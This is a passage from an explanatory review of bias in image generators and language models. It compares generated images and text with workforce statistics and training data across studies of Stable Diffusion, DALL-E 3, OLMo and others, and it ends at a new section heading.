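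Removing images or text from the training data affects generative models more directly than classifiers. If a filter removes a tenth of the images of women from a dataset, a classifier may still recognise women well, but a generative model that learns the filtered data perfectly will generate women less often.

Label bias is also easier to fix once someone has found it. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm could remove most of the measured bias with one new label calculated from records it already had. A crawl contains far too many associations for a single correction like that to fix.

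## Do image generators exaggerate their training data or only the real world?

Image generators usually depict the world as more stereotyped than it is. For example, the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images of most jobs is far lower than the share of women who work in them. It is harder to tell whether the share is also lower than in the model's training images, because the answer depends on which of those images a researcher counts.

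### Compared with the workforce

Early audits of image generators compared their output with employment statistics. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion for photos of people in various jobs. The images matched old stereotypes more closely than the current workforce. In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues checked 150 occupations and found that men and white people dominated the images. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Naik and Nushi from the same year, in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within a 5% margin of the US figures.

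Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether later models do better, using four versions of Stable Diffusion and 20 occupations. Ten occupations, such as engineer and firefighter, have historically gone mostly to men, and ten, such as nurse and librarian, mostly to women. For each occupation, each version made 100 images, 20 from each of five prompts that named no gender, such as "a headshot of a surgeon". DeepFace, an attribute classifier, labelled the people in the 8,000 images as men or women. Gupta and Brown then compared women's share of the images with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

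| Stable Diffusion version | Men in the images | Mean gap, all 20 jobs | Mean gap, historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | −41.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | −39.8 points |
| XL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | −45.9 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | −26.0 points |

The minus signs mean that women were rarer in the images than in the workforce. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 did about equally badly, XL did worse, and 3 Medium did best. Almost all of the improvement from XL to 3 Medium came from the historically female occupations. Women hold about 20% of jobs in the historically male occupations on average, but the mean gaps imply that they appeared in only about 3% to 7% of the images of those occupations, depending on the version.

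Some individual gaps were much larger. Women make up 74% of teachers in the US figures but only 17% of the teachers in version 2.1's images. They make up 48% of working scientists but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images.

DeepFace may have inflated the gaps for historically female jobs. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, had people label images from SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of XL. The labellers identified all ten nurses and all ten teachers as women, while DeepFace labelled 40% of XL's nurses and over three quarters of its teachers as men. The discrepancy is large, even though the models and prompts were not identical.

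The choice of occupations also matters. Women's real-world share of jobs averages 50% across Gupta and Brown's 20 occupations, so a comparison with equal shares would have given almost the same mean gaps. Using real-world shares instead of equal shares changes the results only for individual occupations.

An image generator can come close to real-world gender proportions. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared images from two commercial generators, Ideogram and DALL-E 3, with Finnish employment statistics. In occupations with similar numbers of men and women, 48.4% of Ideogram's images showed women, compared with 3.2% of DALL-E 3's. In occupations where women hold more than 90% of the jobs, the figures were 98.3% for Ideogram and 46.8% for DALL-E 3.

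Systems also differ in how they represent race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) put places, occupations and surnames into prompts and compared the people in the images with US demographic data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform.

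### Why a gap with the workforce isn't amplification of the data

Gupta and Brown call the difference between images and workforce an "amplification gap". *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) similarly counts a bias as amplified if a job's majority gender has a larger share in the images than in the US workforce. By this standard, in jobs with a female majority, Stable Diffusion reduced the bias more often than it amplified it, because it drew too many men.

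Neither comparison involves the training data. The gap with the workforce is the sum of two differences:

images − workforce = (images − training data) + (training data − workforce)

The model is responsible only for the difference between the images and the training data. For engineers, the gap between the 10% of women in Stable Diffusion's images and the 19.3% in US architecture and engineering jobs is −9.3 points. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images, then

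−9.3 = −15 + 5.7

and the model has amplified the skew in data that showed more women than the workforce has. But if women are 10% of the engineers in the training images, then

−9.3 = 0 − 9.3

and the model has copied its data exactly.

Both percentages come from Stable Diffusion's training data. Seshadri and colleagues got 25% when they counted all images whose captions contained the word "engineer", and 10% when they excluded captions that mentioned the person's gender.

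### Captions that mention gender

Seshadri and colleagues could check the training data because Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 learned from a public collection, the English part of LAION-5B, with 2.3 billion captioned images. They chose 62 occupations and four prompts:

- a photo of the face of an engineer
- a portrait photo of an engineer
- a photo of an engineer smiling
- a photo of an engineer at work

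The model generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt. For comparison, the team randomly sampled 500 training images whose captions contained the occupation's name. From both sets, they kept only images with a single face to which an automatic classifier could assign a gender with at least 90% confidence.

In this first comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 percentage points. However, the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. Captions were more likely to mention it when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the training images of female mechanics had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

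Suppose a dataset contains 100 images of mechanics, 20 of them women. At these rates, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that don't mention gender. Women are therefore 20% of all mechanics but only about 10% of those with a gender-neutral caption.

A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the gender-neutral captions, so a model that had learned this dataset perfectly would draw about 10% women. Anyone who compared its output with the 20% in the full dataset would report amplification, even though the output matched the images whose captions were most like the prompt. This happened with engineers. Women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions mention gender and 10% of those whose captions don't, and 10% of the engineers the model drew were women.

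Captions and prompts can also differ in meaning. Captions with the word "president" include references to presidents of companies, sports teams and business associations, but the model usually depicted the leader of a country. To correct for this, Seshadri and colleagues converted the captions and prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and selected the 500 captions closest to each prompt. Most of the captions selected for "president" were about heads of state.

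The table shows how the average amplification changed with the choice of captions.

| Training captions in the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Random captions, none that mention gender | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| Most similar captions, none that mention gender | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

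The two corrections together removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4. The rest varied by prompt, from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". It was too small to distinguish from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for the other two. For those two, either the model really amplifies the skew or the captions and prompts still differ in a way the corrections missed.

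### Captions as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues then removed the mismatch entirely by using the training captions as prompts and generating ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because a caption like "young female mechanic" specifies the gender, and the model followed such captions 98% of the time. For captions that don't mention gender, average amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

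The 2.05 points may understate how much the model exaggerates with short prompts. Real captions often contain other clues to gender, such as a beard or a style of clothing. Suppose half of the captions for a job each make a woman 80% likely, and the other half each make a man 80% likely. If guidance raises every 80% to 95%, the model has exaggerated the pattern in every caption, but the overall share of women is still 50%. When the prompt names only the job, there is no exaggeration in the opposite direction to cancel this out. Seshadri and colleagues describe the caption test as a lower bound.

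Some of the remaining skew could come from other data. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions it hasn't published. A comparison with LAION alone can't separate what the image model learned from what the encoder had already learned.

The result also depends on how researchers find the training images. *Fair Diffusion*, a 2023 paper that Seshadri and colleagues discuss, selected training images by how well the images, rather than their captions, matched the prompt, and reported amplification. Roos and colleagues also had no baseline for Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers because of the mismatch between captions and prompts.

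The uncorrected figures for engineers are still cited. In 2026, Smith and colleagues gave the drop from 25% to 10% as their example of amplification, without mentioning the captions.

Seshadri and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce amplification by rewriting the training captions to look more like real prompts. If captions omitted gender as often for women as for men, a prompt for a mechanic in the example above should produce about 20% women instead of 10%, with no change to the training images.

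### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues compared training data with models on a much larger scale. Their software detected 276.8 million people in LAION-400M, and they labelled the 199.9 million who were large enough in the picture to classify. Men were about 55% of those with a clear gender. In a check on 648 images, human labellers never labelled someone a woman when the software had labelled them a man, or the reverse, although the software sometimes inferred gender from clothing when a person was mostly hidden.

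Besides linking men with crime-related words, the captions differed in tone. The team found that 33% of the captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern.

To test whether such patterns carry over into models, the team collected words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and used more than 2,600 that were common enough in the captions. For each word, they took the images that showed only men or only women and calculated women's share. They then measured the gender bias of two kinds of model:

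- Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated up to 100 usable images per word from prompts like "a picture of a sailor", and the team counted the women.
- CLIP doesn't generate images, so the team measured whether it rated each word as more similar to pictures of women or to pictures of men.

This is a rare comparison of a generator and a matching model trained on closely related data. The CLIP models were trained on LAION-400M itself, and Stable Diffusion on parts of the larger LAION-5B, which the team expected to have a similar mix of content.

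The team fitted a straight line to the results:

model bias = a + b × dataset bias

The line's R², the fraction of the variation between words that it accounts for, was 0.63 to 0.64 for Stable Diffusion. For CLIP it was 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the pictures of men and women in the test, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M. How often a word appears with women in the data therefore predicts the bias of both kinds of model about equally well.

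However, R² measures how predictable the bias is, not whether the model amplifies it. The table shows the share of women that each of four imaginary generators draws for three words.

| Women in the training data | Exact copy | a = −50, b = 2 | a = 25, b = 0.5 | a = −20, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 60% | 50% |

All four generators have an R² of 1 because a straight line predicts their output perfectly. But the generator with a slope (b) of 2 amplifies the skew, and the one with a slope of 0.5 dampens it. The generator in the last column lowers the share of women by 20 percentage points for every word, which amplifies the skew of male words and removes the skew of female ones. Identifying amplification therefore requires both the slope and the level (a) of the line.

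Even the slope would be hard to interpret here. For CLIP, dataset bias is a percentage and model bias is a difference in similarity, so a slope of 1 has no special meaning. For Stable Diffusion, both are percentages, but the share of women in the data includes images whose captions mention gender. If people mention gender mostly when it is unusual, these images make the data look more balanced than the images whose captions resemble the prompts. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly could then have a slope above 1.

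Girrbach and colleagues report that the data linearly predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure measures correlation, so it doesn't show how much of the bias the data causes or how much the model adds. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points. Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect associations, for instance when a word often appears with another word that has a strong gender skew, and some could come from amplification by the model.

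The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. It is still unclear whether the close link found for gender between training data and output also holds for race.

### Generators that rewrite the prompt

Companies rarely publish the training images of their commercial generators, so outsiders can usually compare the output only with real-world proportions or with an equal split between groups. Some companies also change the prompt before the image model receives it, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

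OpenAI described how this worked in DALL-E 3. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then instructed ChatGPT, which turned users' requests into detailed prompts, to describe more diverse people when a request didn't specify these traits. The company acknowledged that the resulting mix of people might not match any particular culture or region. Early versions of this approach sometimes added people to scenes that had none. A further rewriting step raised OpenAI's internal score for this task from 64.0 to as much as 77.1, but the company launched without it, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

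Rewriting prompts can make generated images more diverse without changing the model or its training data. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Beyond Overcorrection*, using 60 prompts. Twenty left gender and race open, such as "farmer", and the others implied one of them, such as "pope" or "samurai". The team used a language model, Llama 3, to identify which details each prompt left open and add varied descriptions only for those. Without rewriting, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced mostly narrow, stereotypical images for the open prompts. With rewriting, those images became much more diverse, and images for the other prompts matched the expected gender or race more often.

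Adding diversity without regard to context causes different errors. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people after it produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests of nine generators, Adobe Firefly produced the most diverse images for open prompts but more often changed a gender or race that the prompt implied.

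Diversity instructions from users can overshoot too. Raza and colleagues asked five generators for people in five occupations, with and without a request for diversity. With the request, Grok-2's CEOs went from no women to only women, and SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black. Each result rests on ten images or fewer, but the pattern is plausible because the model makes each image separately. It can't balance one image against the next, and the same instruction may push them all in the same direction. A system that describes a different person for each image avoids this problem.

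The language model that rewrites the prompts can also add stereotypes. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate images of people from 206 countries in everyday situations, such as jogging or drinking coffee. In 28.4% of the images, people wore traditional clothes, sometimes in situations where these were impractical. Alsudais could check the rewritten prompts for DALL-E 3 because OpenAI's developer interface returned them. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for images with such clothes and 16.6% of those for other images. Some of the stereotyping evidently began in the rewritten prompts, though the image model may still have added traditional clothes by itself in many cases.

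Prompt rewriting may help explain why audits of DALL-E 3 disagree. *The Digital Mirror* found that the model drew almost no women in gender-balanced jobs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that DALL-E 3 drew 86% men and 90% white people for prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor". But seven of the ten CEOs in Raza and colleagues' neutral test were women, and eight were Asian. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that 73% of the pilots DALL-E drew were women, while women hold about 9% of pilots' jobs in the US. The audits used different prompts and sample sizes, and the hidden instructions may have differed too. OpenAI noted in 2023 that ChatGPT and the developer interface sometimes applied different safeguards, which could produce different results.

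ChatGPT's replacement for DALL-E 3, 4o image generation, depicted a somewhat more varied mix of people. In OpenAI's tests, the share of men fell from 86% to 79% and the share of white people from 90% to 67%. On prompts with one historically correct answer, such as "the founding fathers", the people in its images matched expectations 97% of the time, up from 92%. OpenAI said it planned to add more diverse examples to the model's post-training, which would change the model itself and not just its prompts.

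A more recent audit, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026), found extreme and opposite results for two commercial systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each system made 400 images for each of four prompts that specified nothing about the person. The table gives the share of women according to DeepFace.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
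|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

DeepFace labelled about 96% of the people generated by Gemini and GPT Image as white. It labelled no one as Black in 1,600 Gemini images, and 38 people as Black in the GPT Image output.

If both companies had trained on web images with a gender mix like LAION-400M's, and both models had reproduced that mix, each would have drawn slightly more men than women. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Balestrio treated both systems as black boxes, so the audit can't show whether the cause was unusual training data, amplification, post-training or hidden prompt rewriting. But the contrast shows that a public web crawl is a poor guide to what a commercial generator will draw, even though it predicted much of the gender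 bias in Stable Diffusion.

The results in this test were not balanced, whatever intervention the companies use. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains no results on gender or race, so the company's published figures can't show whether its newer models do better.

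## How closely does generated text follow the bias of its training text?

Outsiders can't compare the output of most chatbots and commercial image generators with the training data, because the companies keep the data secret. The Allen Institute for AI, however, publishes its OLMo language models along with their training text and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Researchers can count how often the training text links women with engineering, check whether the model links them as often, and find when in training a bias grows or shrinks.

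Pretraining produces a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. In OLMo 3, a recent version, post-training then takes three stages:

- Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to favour the better one.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for solving tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems.

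### The first OLMo model and its training text

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared the original OLMo 7B with Dolma, its three-trillion-token training dataset. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents that mentioned it and looked for gendered words, such as "she" or "father", in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 85%.

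The team then generated over 3 million responses with three versions of the model: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with both instruction and preference tuning. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the engineer". The team labelled a response male or female if all its gendered words were of that gender, and discarded the rest.

The measure of bias is how far each occupation is from an even split between women and men. If women are 20% of the engineers, the distance is 30 percentage points. The table gives averages of this distance over the occupations.

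| | Distance from an even split | Change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 25 points | – |
| Base model | 35 points | −8.5 points |
| After instruction tuning | 21 points | +10.5 points |
| After preference tuning | 25 points | +27.1 points |

The base model's output was further from an even gender split than its training text, Dolma. After preference tuning, the average distance was the same as Dolma's, but Dolma leans male in most occupations, while the tuned model over-represented women in most of them. In architecture and engineering, the paper's figures imply that women's share was 19% in Dolma, 12% in the base model's output and 70% after preference tuning.

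The last column measures only the change in women's share, though Thaler and colleagues call a positive number amplification and a negative one de-amplification. Where women are already a minority, a fall in their share makes the skew worse, so the base model's −8.5 is mostly amplification in the usual sense. Thaler and colleagues also conclude that the base model amplifies gender bias. The formula that Seshadri and colleagues used for image generators, applied to the average distances, gives +10 points for the base model, −4 after instruction tuning and 0 after preference tuning. The last figure is 0 because the skew reversed, which the formula can't detect.

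Part of the base model's ten-point amplification may come from the counting method. The team classified single sentences in Dolma but whole responses in the output, and they discarded responses that mentioned both genders. Suppose each response mentions two people, each with an independent 75% chance of being a man. Both are men in 56% of responses and both are women in 6%. Once the mixed responses are discarded, 90% of the rest are male, even though the model has copied the 75% exactly. The effect should be smaller in real responses, because most probably follow one main character, but it works in the same direction as the reported amplification.

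The caption problem from image data may also arise here. Dolma contains phrases like "the first female engineer", where the writer mentions gender because it is unusual for the job. The prompts don't resemble sentences with such phrases, and Thaler and colleagues didn't separate those sentences from the rest.

The evidence that generated text follows the bias of its training data is stronger than the evidence that it amplifies that bias. Occupations with more female words in Dolma also had more women in the base model's output, and this correlation was strong across all prompts and sampling settings. The prompt and settings such as temperature together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share.

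### When a model learns its stereotypes

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked bias during training across more than 780 checkpoints of OLMo 2 and other open models. Early checkpoints write too poorly to answer questions, so the team used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

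In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language skills, and then changed little. The team also counted how often the paired words occurred together in samples of the training text. At the start of training, these counts were unrelated to the model's preferences. After 2,000 steps, the model was more likely to prefer a stereotype if its words often occurred together in the text, and this remained true through pretraining and post-training. This pattern fits the idea that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns any other common word combination.

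Models trained on the same text can still differ in bias. Ten models with the same training text but different random starting points had similar overall scores, yet their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. Changing the text also had unpredictable effects, although the general pattern of bias stayed much the same across the 25 mixtures of text tested. Removing the discussion site Reddit from one mixture brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other.

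### A newer model that favours women

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied the OLMo 3 base model and the model after each of three post-training stages. They generated 19,200 short narratives about people in 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary. The prompt stated the person's gender for half of the narratives and left it to the model for the other half. Another language model read each narrative and labelled the person male, female or unclear. Its label was correct for 90.5% of the narratives with a stated gender.

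When the prompt left gender open, female characters were more likely after every stage of post-training than in the base model. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. How much this raises the share of female characters depends on the base model's share.

| Women in the base model's narratives | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
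|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |

Most of the increase came at the first stage. The later increases are much less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the last figure (2.14 to 4.62) includes the estimates for both earlier stages. Some of the first increase could come from the wording of the prompts, because a base model can't follow instructions and the team had to phrase its prompt as the opening of a text. This problem is greater in Thaler and colleagues' comparison, because their tuned models received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is an engineer", which are quite unlike the base model's openings.

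### Why do the two base models disagree?

Even before post-training, OLMo 3 wrote about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues studied. The original OLMo base model under-represented women in most occupations. Post-training can't explain this difference, since neither model had undergone it.

The two models learned from different text, and the newer text may link women with more jobs. It may also include stories written by chatbots that already favoured female characters. Gadhia and colleagues examined the instruction data but not the pretraining text, so it is still unknown whether the OLMo 3 base model reproduces the bias in its pretraining text.

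The prompts also differed, which could matter just as much. Thaler and colleagues used openings like "The engineer went to", which could begin almost any kind of text. Gadhia and colleagues asked for a personal narrative about someone's background, aspirations and challenges, and told the model to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity". Personal narratives may feature more women than news reports or manuals do, and mentioning gender directly may also have an effect. Running both sets of prompts on both base models would show how much the wording matters.

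### Overall share and stereotype

A model can write about more women and still divide jobs between men and women as it did before. The table shows an imaginary model that writes about two occupations, and two ways post-training might change it.

| | Women among engineers | Women among nurses | Average share | Gap between the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60 points |
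| Higher overall share | 44% | 93% | 68% | 49 points |
| Weaker stereotype | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points |

In the second row, post-training multiplied the odds that a person is a woman by 3.14 in both jobs. The gap in percentage points shrinks a little, but only because the nurses' share can't go above 100%. The odds that a nurse is a woman are still 16 times the odds that an engineer is, as in the base model. In the third row, women are no more common overall, but gender depends much less on the job.

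OLMo 3 looks more like the second row. The odds of a character being a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. That makes the odds for secretaries well over a thousand times those for carpenters, so the choice of job mattered far more than post-training. These figures pool all four checkpoints and assume that post-training multiplied the odds equally in every occupation, so they can't show whether the stereotype changed. The separate results for each checkpoint are better evidence, and in them male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to get a female character.

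Commercial models follow the same pattern. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten post-trained models, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, for story openings about people in 106 occupations, and inferred gender from the main character's name. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

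The team then ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared the ranking with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how male each job seemed. All ten models' rankings matched the ratings more closely than the employment figures. The smallest Gemma 2 model put about 87% of all pairs of occupations in the same order as the ratings, and 83% in the same order as the employment figures. For GPT-4o the difference was only about one percentage point. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, had already found that four earlier models matched people's perceptions of jobs more closely than they matched official statistics, and exaggerated both.

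Perhaps this happens because people write about jobs as they imagine them. Training text shows who appears as a nurse in stories, jokes and news reports, rather than who works as one. Only counting these portrayals in the training text could confirm this explanation, and Chen and colleagues didn't have such a count for the commercial models.

Both sentences in each of Yahia and colleagues' pairs concern the same group, so their study also tests stereotypes rather than overall shares. Post-training changed the models' stereotyped preferences only slightly and in no consistent direction. Stereotypes about professions grew 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2. To find which parts of a model's internal activity produced the stereotype, the team disrupted the word that named the group and then restored parts of that activity. Base and post-trained models used nearly the same parts,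 and activity copied from one version restored the preference in the other about as well as the other's own activity did. Post-training appears to leave the learned association in place, at least in these models, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

The original OLMo model fits this account less well. After preference tuning, women's share in its output was 51 points higher than in Dolma for architecture and engineering, but only 10 points higher for construction and 7 for installation and repair. The model still associated manual work with men, but it now associated engineering with women. The correlation between Dolma and the output also fell from strong in the base model to moderate or low in the tuned versions. So post-training can change which jobs a model associates with women, but not reliably.

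### Where the shift towards women comes from

Chen and colleagues suspected post-training because GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common, made 82% of its characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from modern models in size and training text, and the OLMo 3 base model favoured women before any post-training, so comparing old and new models can't isolate the cause. The rise between OLMo 3 checkpoints is better evidence that post-training contributes.

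The increase does not come from a predominance of women in the post-training data. In OLMo 3's instruction data, female words such as "she" and "mother" were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, or about 52% of gendered words. Most mentions of the 284 occupations the team checked referred to men. The instruction data for the original OLMo model was 61% male in sentences about occupations, yet instruction tuning raised women's share of that model's output too.

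For the OLMo 3 occupation count, Gadhia and colleagues labelled the gender of workers in the users' requests, but instruction tuning usually trains a model only on the answers, which might contain more female characters. Instruction tuning could also change the kind of text a model writes, for example from news towards friendly profiles, and so bring out associations already in the pretraining text.

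Preference tuning has another way to move a model beyond its data. Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the original model's preference data leaned male by 12.8% and the rejected ones by 20.4%. Both sets leaned male, but the training rewards the difference between them. In the ideal case, the method used for both OLMo models changes the odds of a female character according to

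new odds = old odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

The preference odds are how often an answer with a woman beats an otherwise equal answer with a man, divided by how often it loses. The setting β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point, and a common value is 0.1. If answers with women win just 51% of the time, the preference odds are 51/49 ≈ 1.04. Raised to the power 1/β = 10, this is about 1.5, so an even split between men and women would become roughly 60/40. Real training may not reach this ideal, and raters judge whole answers rather than the characters' gender. Still, by this formula, a barely visible imbalance in the ratings could produce a large one in the output, which plain word counts would miss.

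### Animal stories

The preference for female characters doesn't extend to every kind of story. In *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a line in which a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The models could write up to three sentences. The team identified each animal's gender from the pronouns in 23,800 stories.

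The human comparison is a survey in which 1,327 people continued almost the same line. *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), an earlier project by Walsh and the data-journalism site The Pudding, provides figures for published books. The team read about 300 popular children's books and recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters.

| Source of the stories | Female | Male | Neutral, no pronoun or other | Female share of gendered animals |
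|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular children's books | 31.3% | 66.1% | 2.6% | 32% |
| Survey responses | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% | 25% |
| Six models, all stories | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 5% |
| Six models, river stories only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% | 8% |

The models produced female animals about a sixth as often as the people in the survey. But the survey stories were all set at a river, and in the models' own river stories the figure is closer to a fifth. The share of female animals in the books was about 14 times the models' share, but this comparison is looser because a book has far more room to reveal a character's gender than a three-sentence story.

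In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias, and that this has nearly erased female animals. The results partly support this, since the models used "it" or no pronoun for 96% of birds and 82% of cats, which children's books more often make female.

But neutral language can't be the whole explanation. Among the animals given a gender, only 5% were female, compared with 25% in the survey. The most neutral model, OLMo 3, avoided gender in 85% of its stories, yet 22% of its gendered animals were female, the highest share of the six models and close to the survey's. Mistral Medium was the second most neutral, but less than 1% of its gendered animals were female. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and made 65% of all its animals male, up from 40% for the older GPT-4o.

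Finkley and colleagues tested OLMo 3 in the same size as Gadhia and colleagues did. The model favoured women when writing about people at work, but nearly four in five of its gendered animals were male. Its tilt towards women in stories about jobs therefore doesn't seem to extend to female characters in general. Developers may have paid more attention to stories about doctors and engineers than to stories about bears, as Finkley and colleagues expected when they chose the topic. The training text may also contain more male animals. The 300 popular books suggest that it does, but they are not a sample of what any of these models learned from.

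### How the texts describe women

A model can write about more female characters and still portray them differently from male ones. Among Gadhia and colleagues' narratives with a stated gender, the base model's stories about women were more varied in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied. Stories about women became only slightly more varied after instruction tuning, and after the later stages they were not detectably more varied than in the base model. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues found that generated children's stories contained 55% more appearance-related attributes when the main character was a girl instead of a boy.

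Age is a useful test of portrayal because portrayed ages can be compared with real ones. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, nine language models and ChatGPT's résumés with US census data. The census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men, but women consistently appeared younger than men online. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, whose true ages the researchers could look up, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in their pictures.

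The language models had learned a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, words for kinds of people that were more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 words. The model associated "intern" with youth and women, and "chairman of the board" with old age and men. This correlation alone doesn't show that a model treats women as younger than men in the same job.

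Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under 16 male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. For the same job, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had almost a year less experience. When ChatGPT chose the name and gender itself, the age gap was 1.3 years.

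Guilbeault and colleagues say that ChatGPT amplifies age-related gender bias, but they compare its output with the census, not with its training text. The 1.6-year age gap between men and women in ChatGPT's résumés is larger than the gap in the workforce and much smaller than the gap among film celebrities on IMDb. It would count as dampening if all the training text resembled IMDb, and as amplification if the text resembled the census. The résumés distort the real world, and the distortion probably came from the web, but OpenAI hasn't published the training text, so we can't tell whether the model made it stronger or weaker.

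## Are language models less fair than classical models when they make the same decisions?

A language model can make the same decisions about the same people as a classical model if the prompt describes each person and asks for a decision, so researchers can compare the two models' errors directly. On tables of personal data, such as census records, a language model that has seen no examples of the task usually treats groups less equally than a classical model trained on it. Fine-tuning the language model removes most or all of the difference. For job applications, audits of language models have found bias in opposite directions, and few of them include a classical model.

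### Turning a person into a prompt

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, turned each row of a table into a short list, with lines such as "age: 24", "occupation: Sales" and "sex: Female". Above the list, they instructed the model to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year and to answer with one of two phrases. A CV is already text, so researchers only have to add a job description and ask for a score or a yes or no.

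Unlike a classical model, a language model can make predictions without training on labelled rows for the task (zero-shot prediction). In that case, if it treats "Female" as a sign of a low income, it must have learned this in pretraining or post-training. The prompt can also add bias through its wording, the features it lists and any examples it includes.

### Income, reoffending and credit

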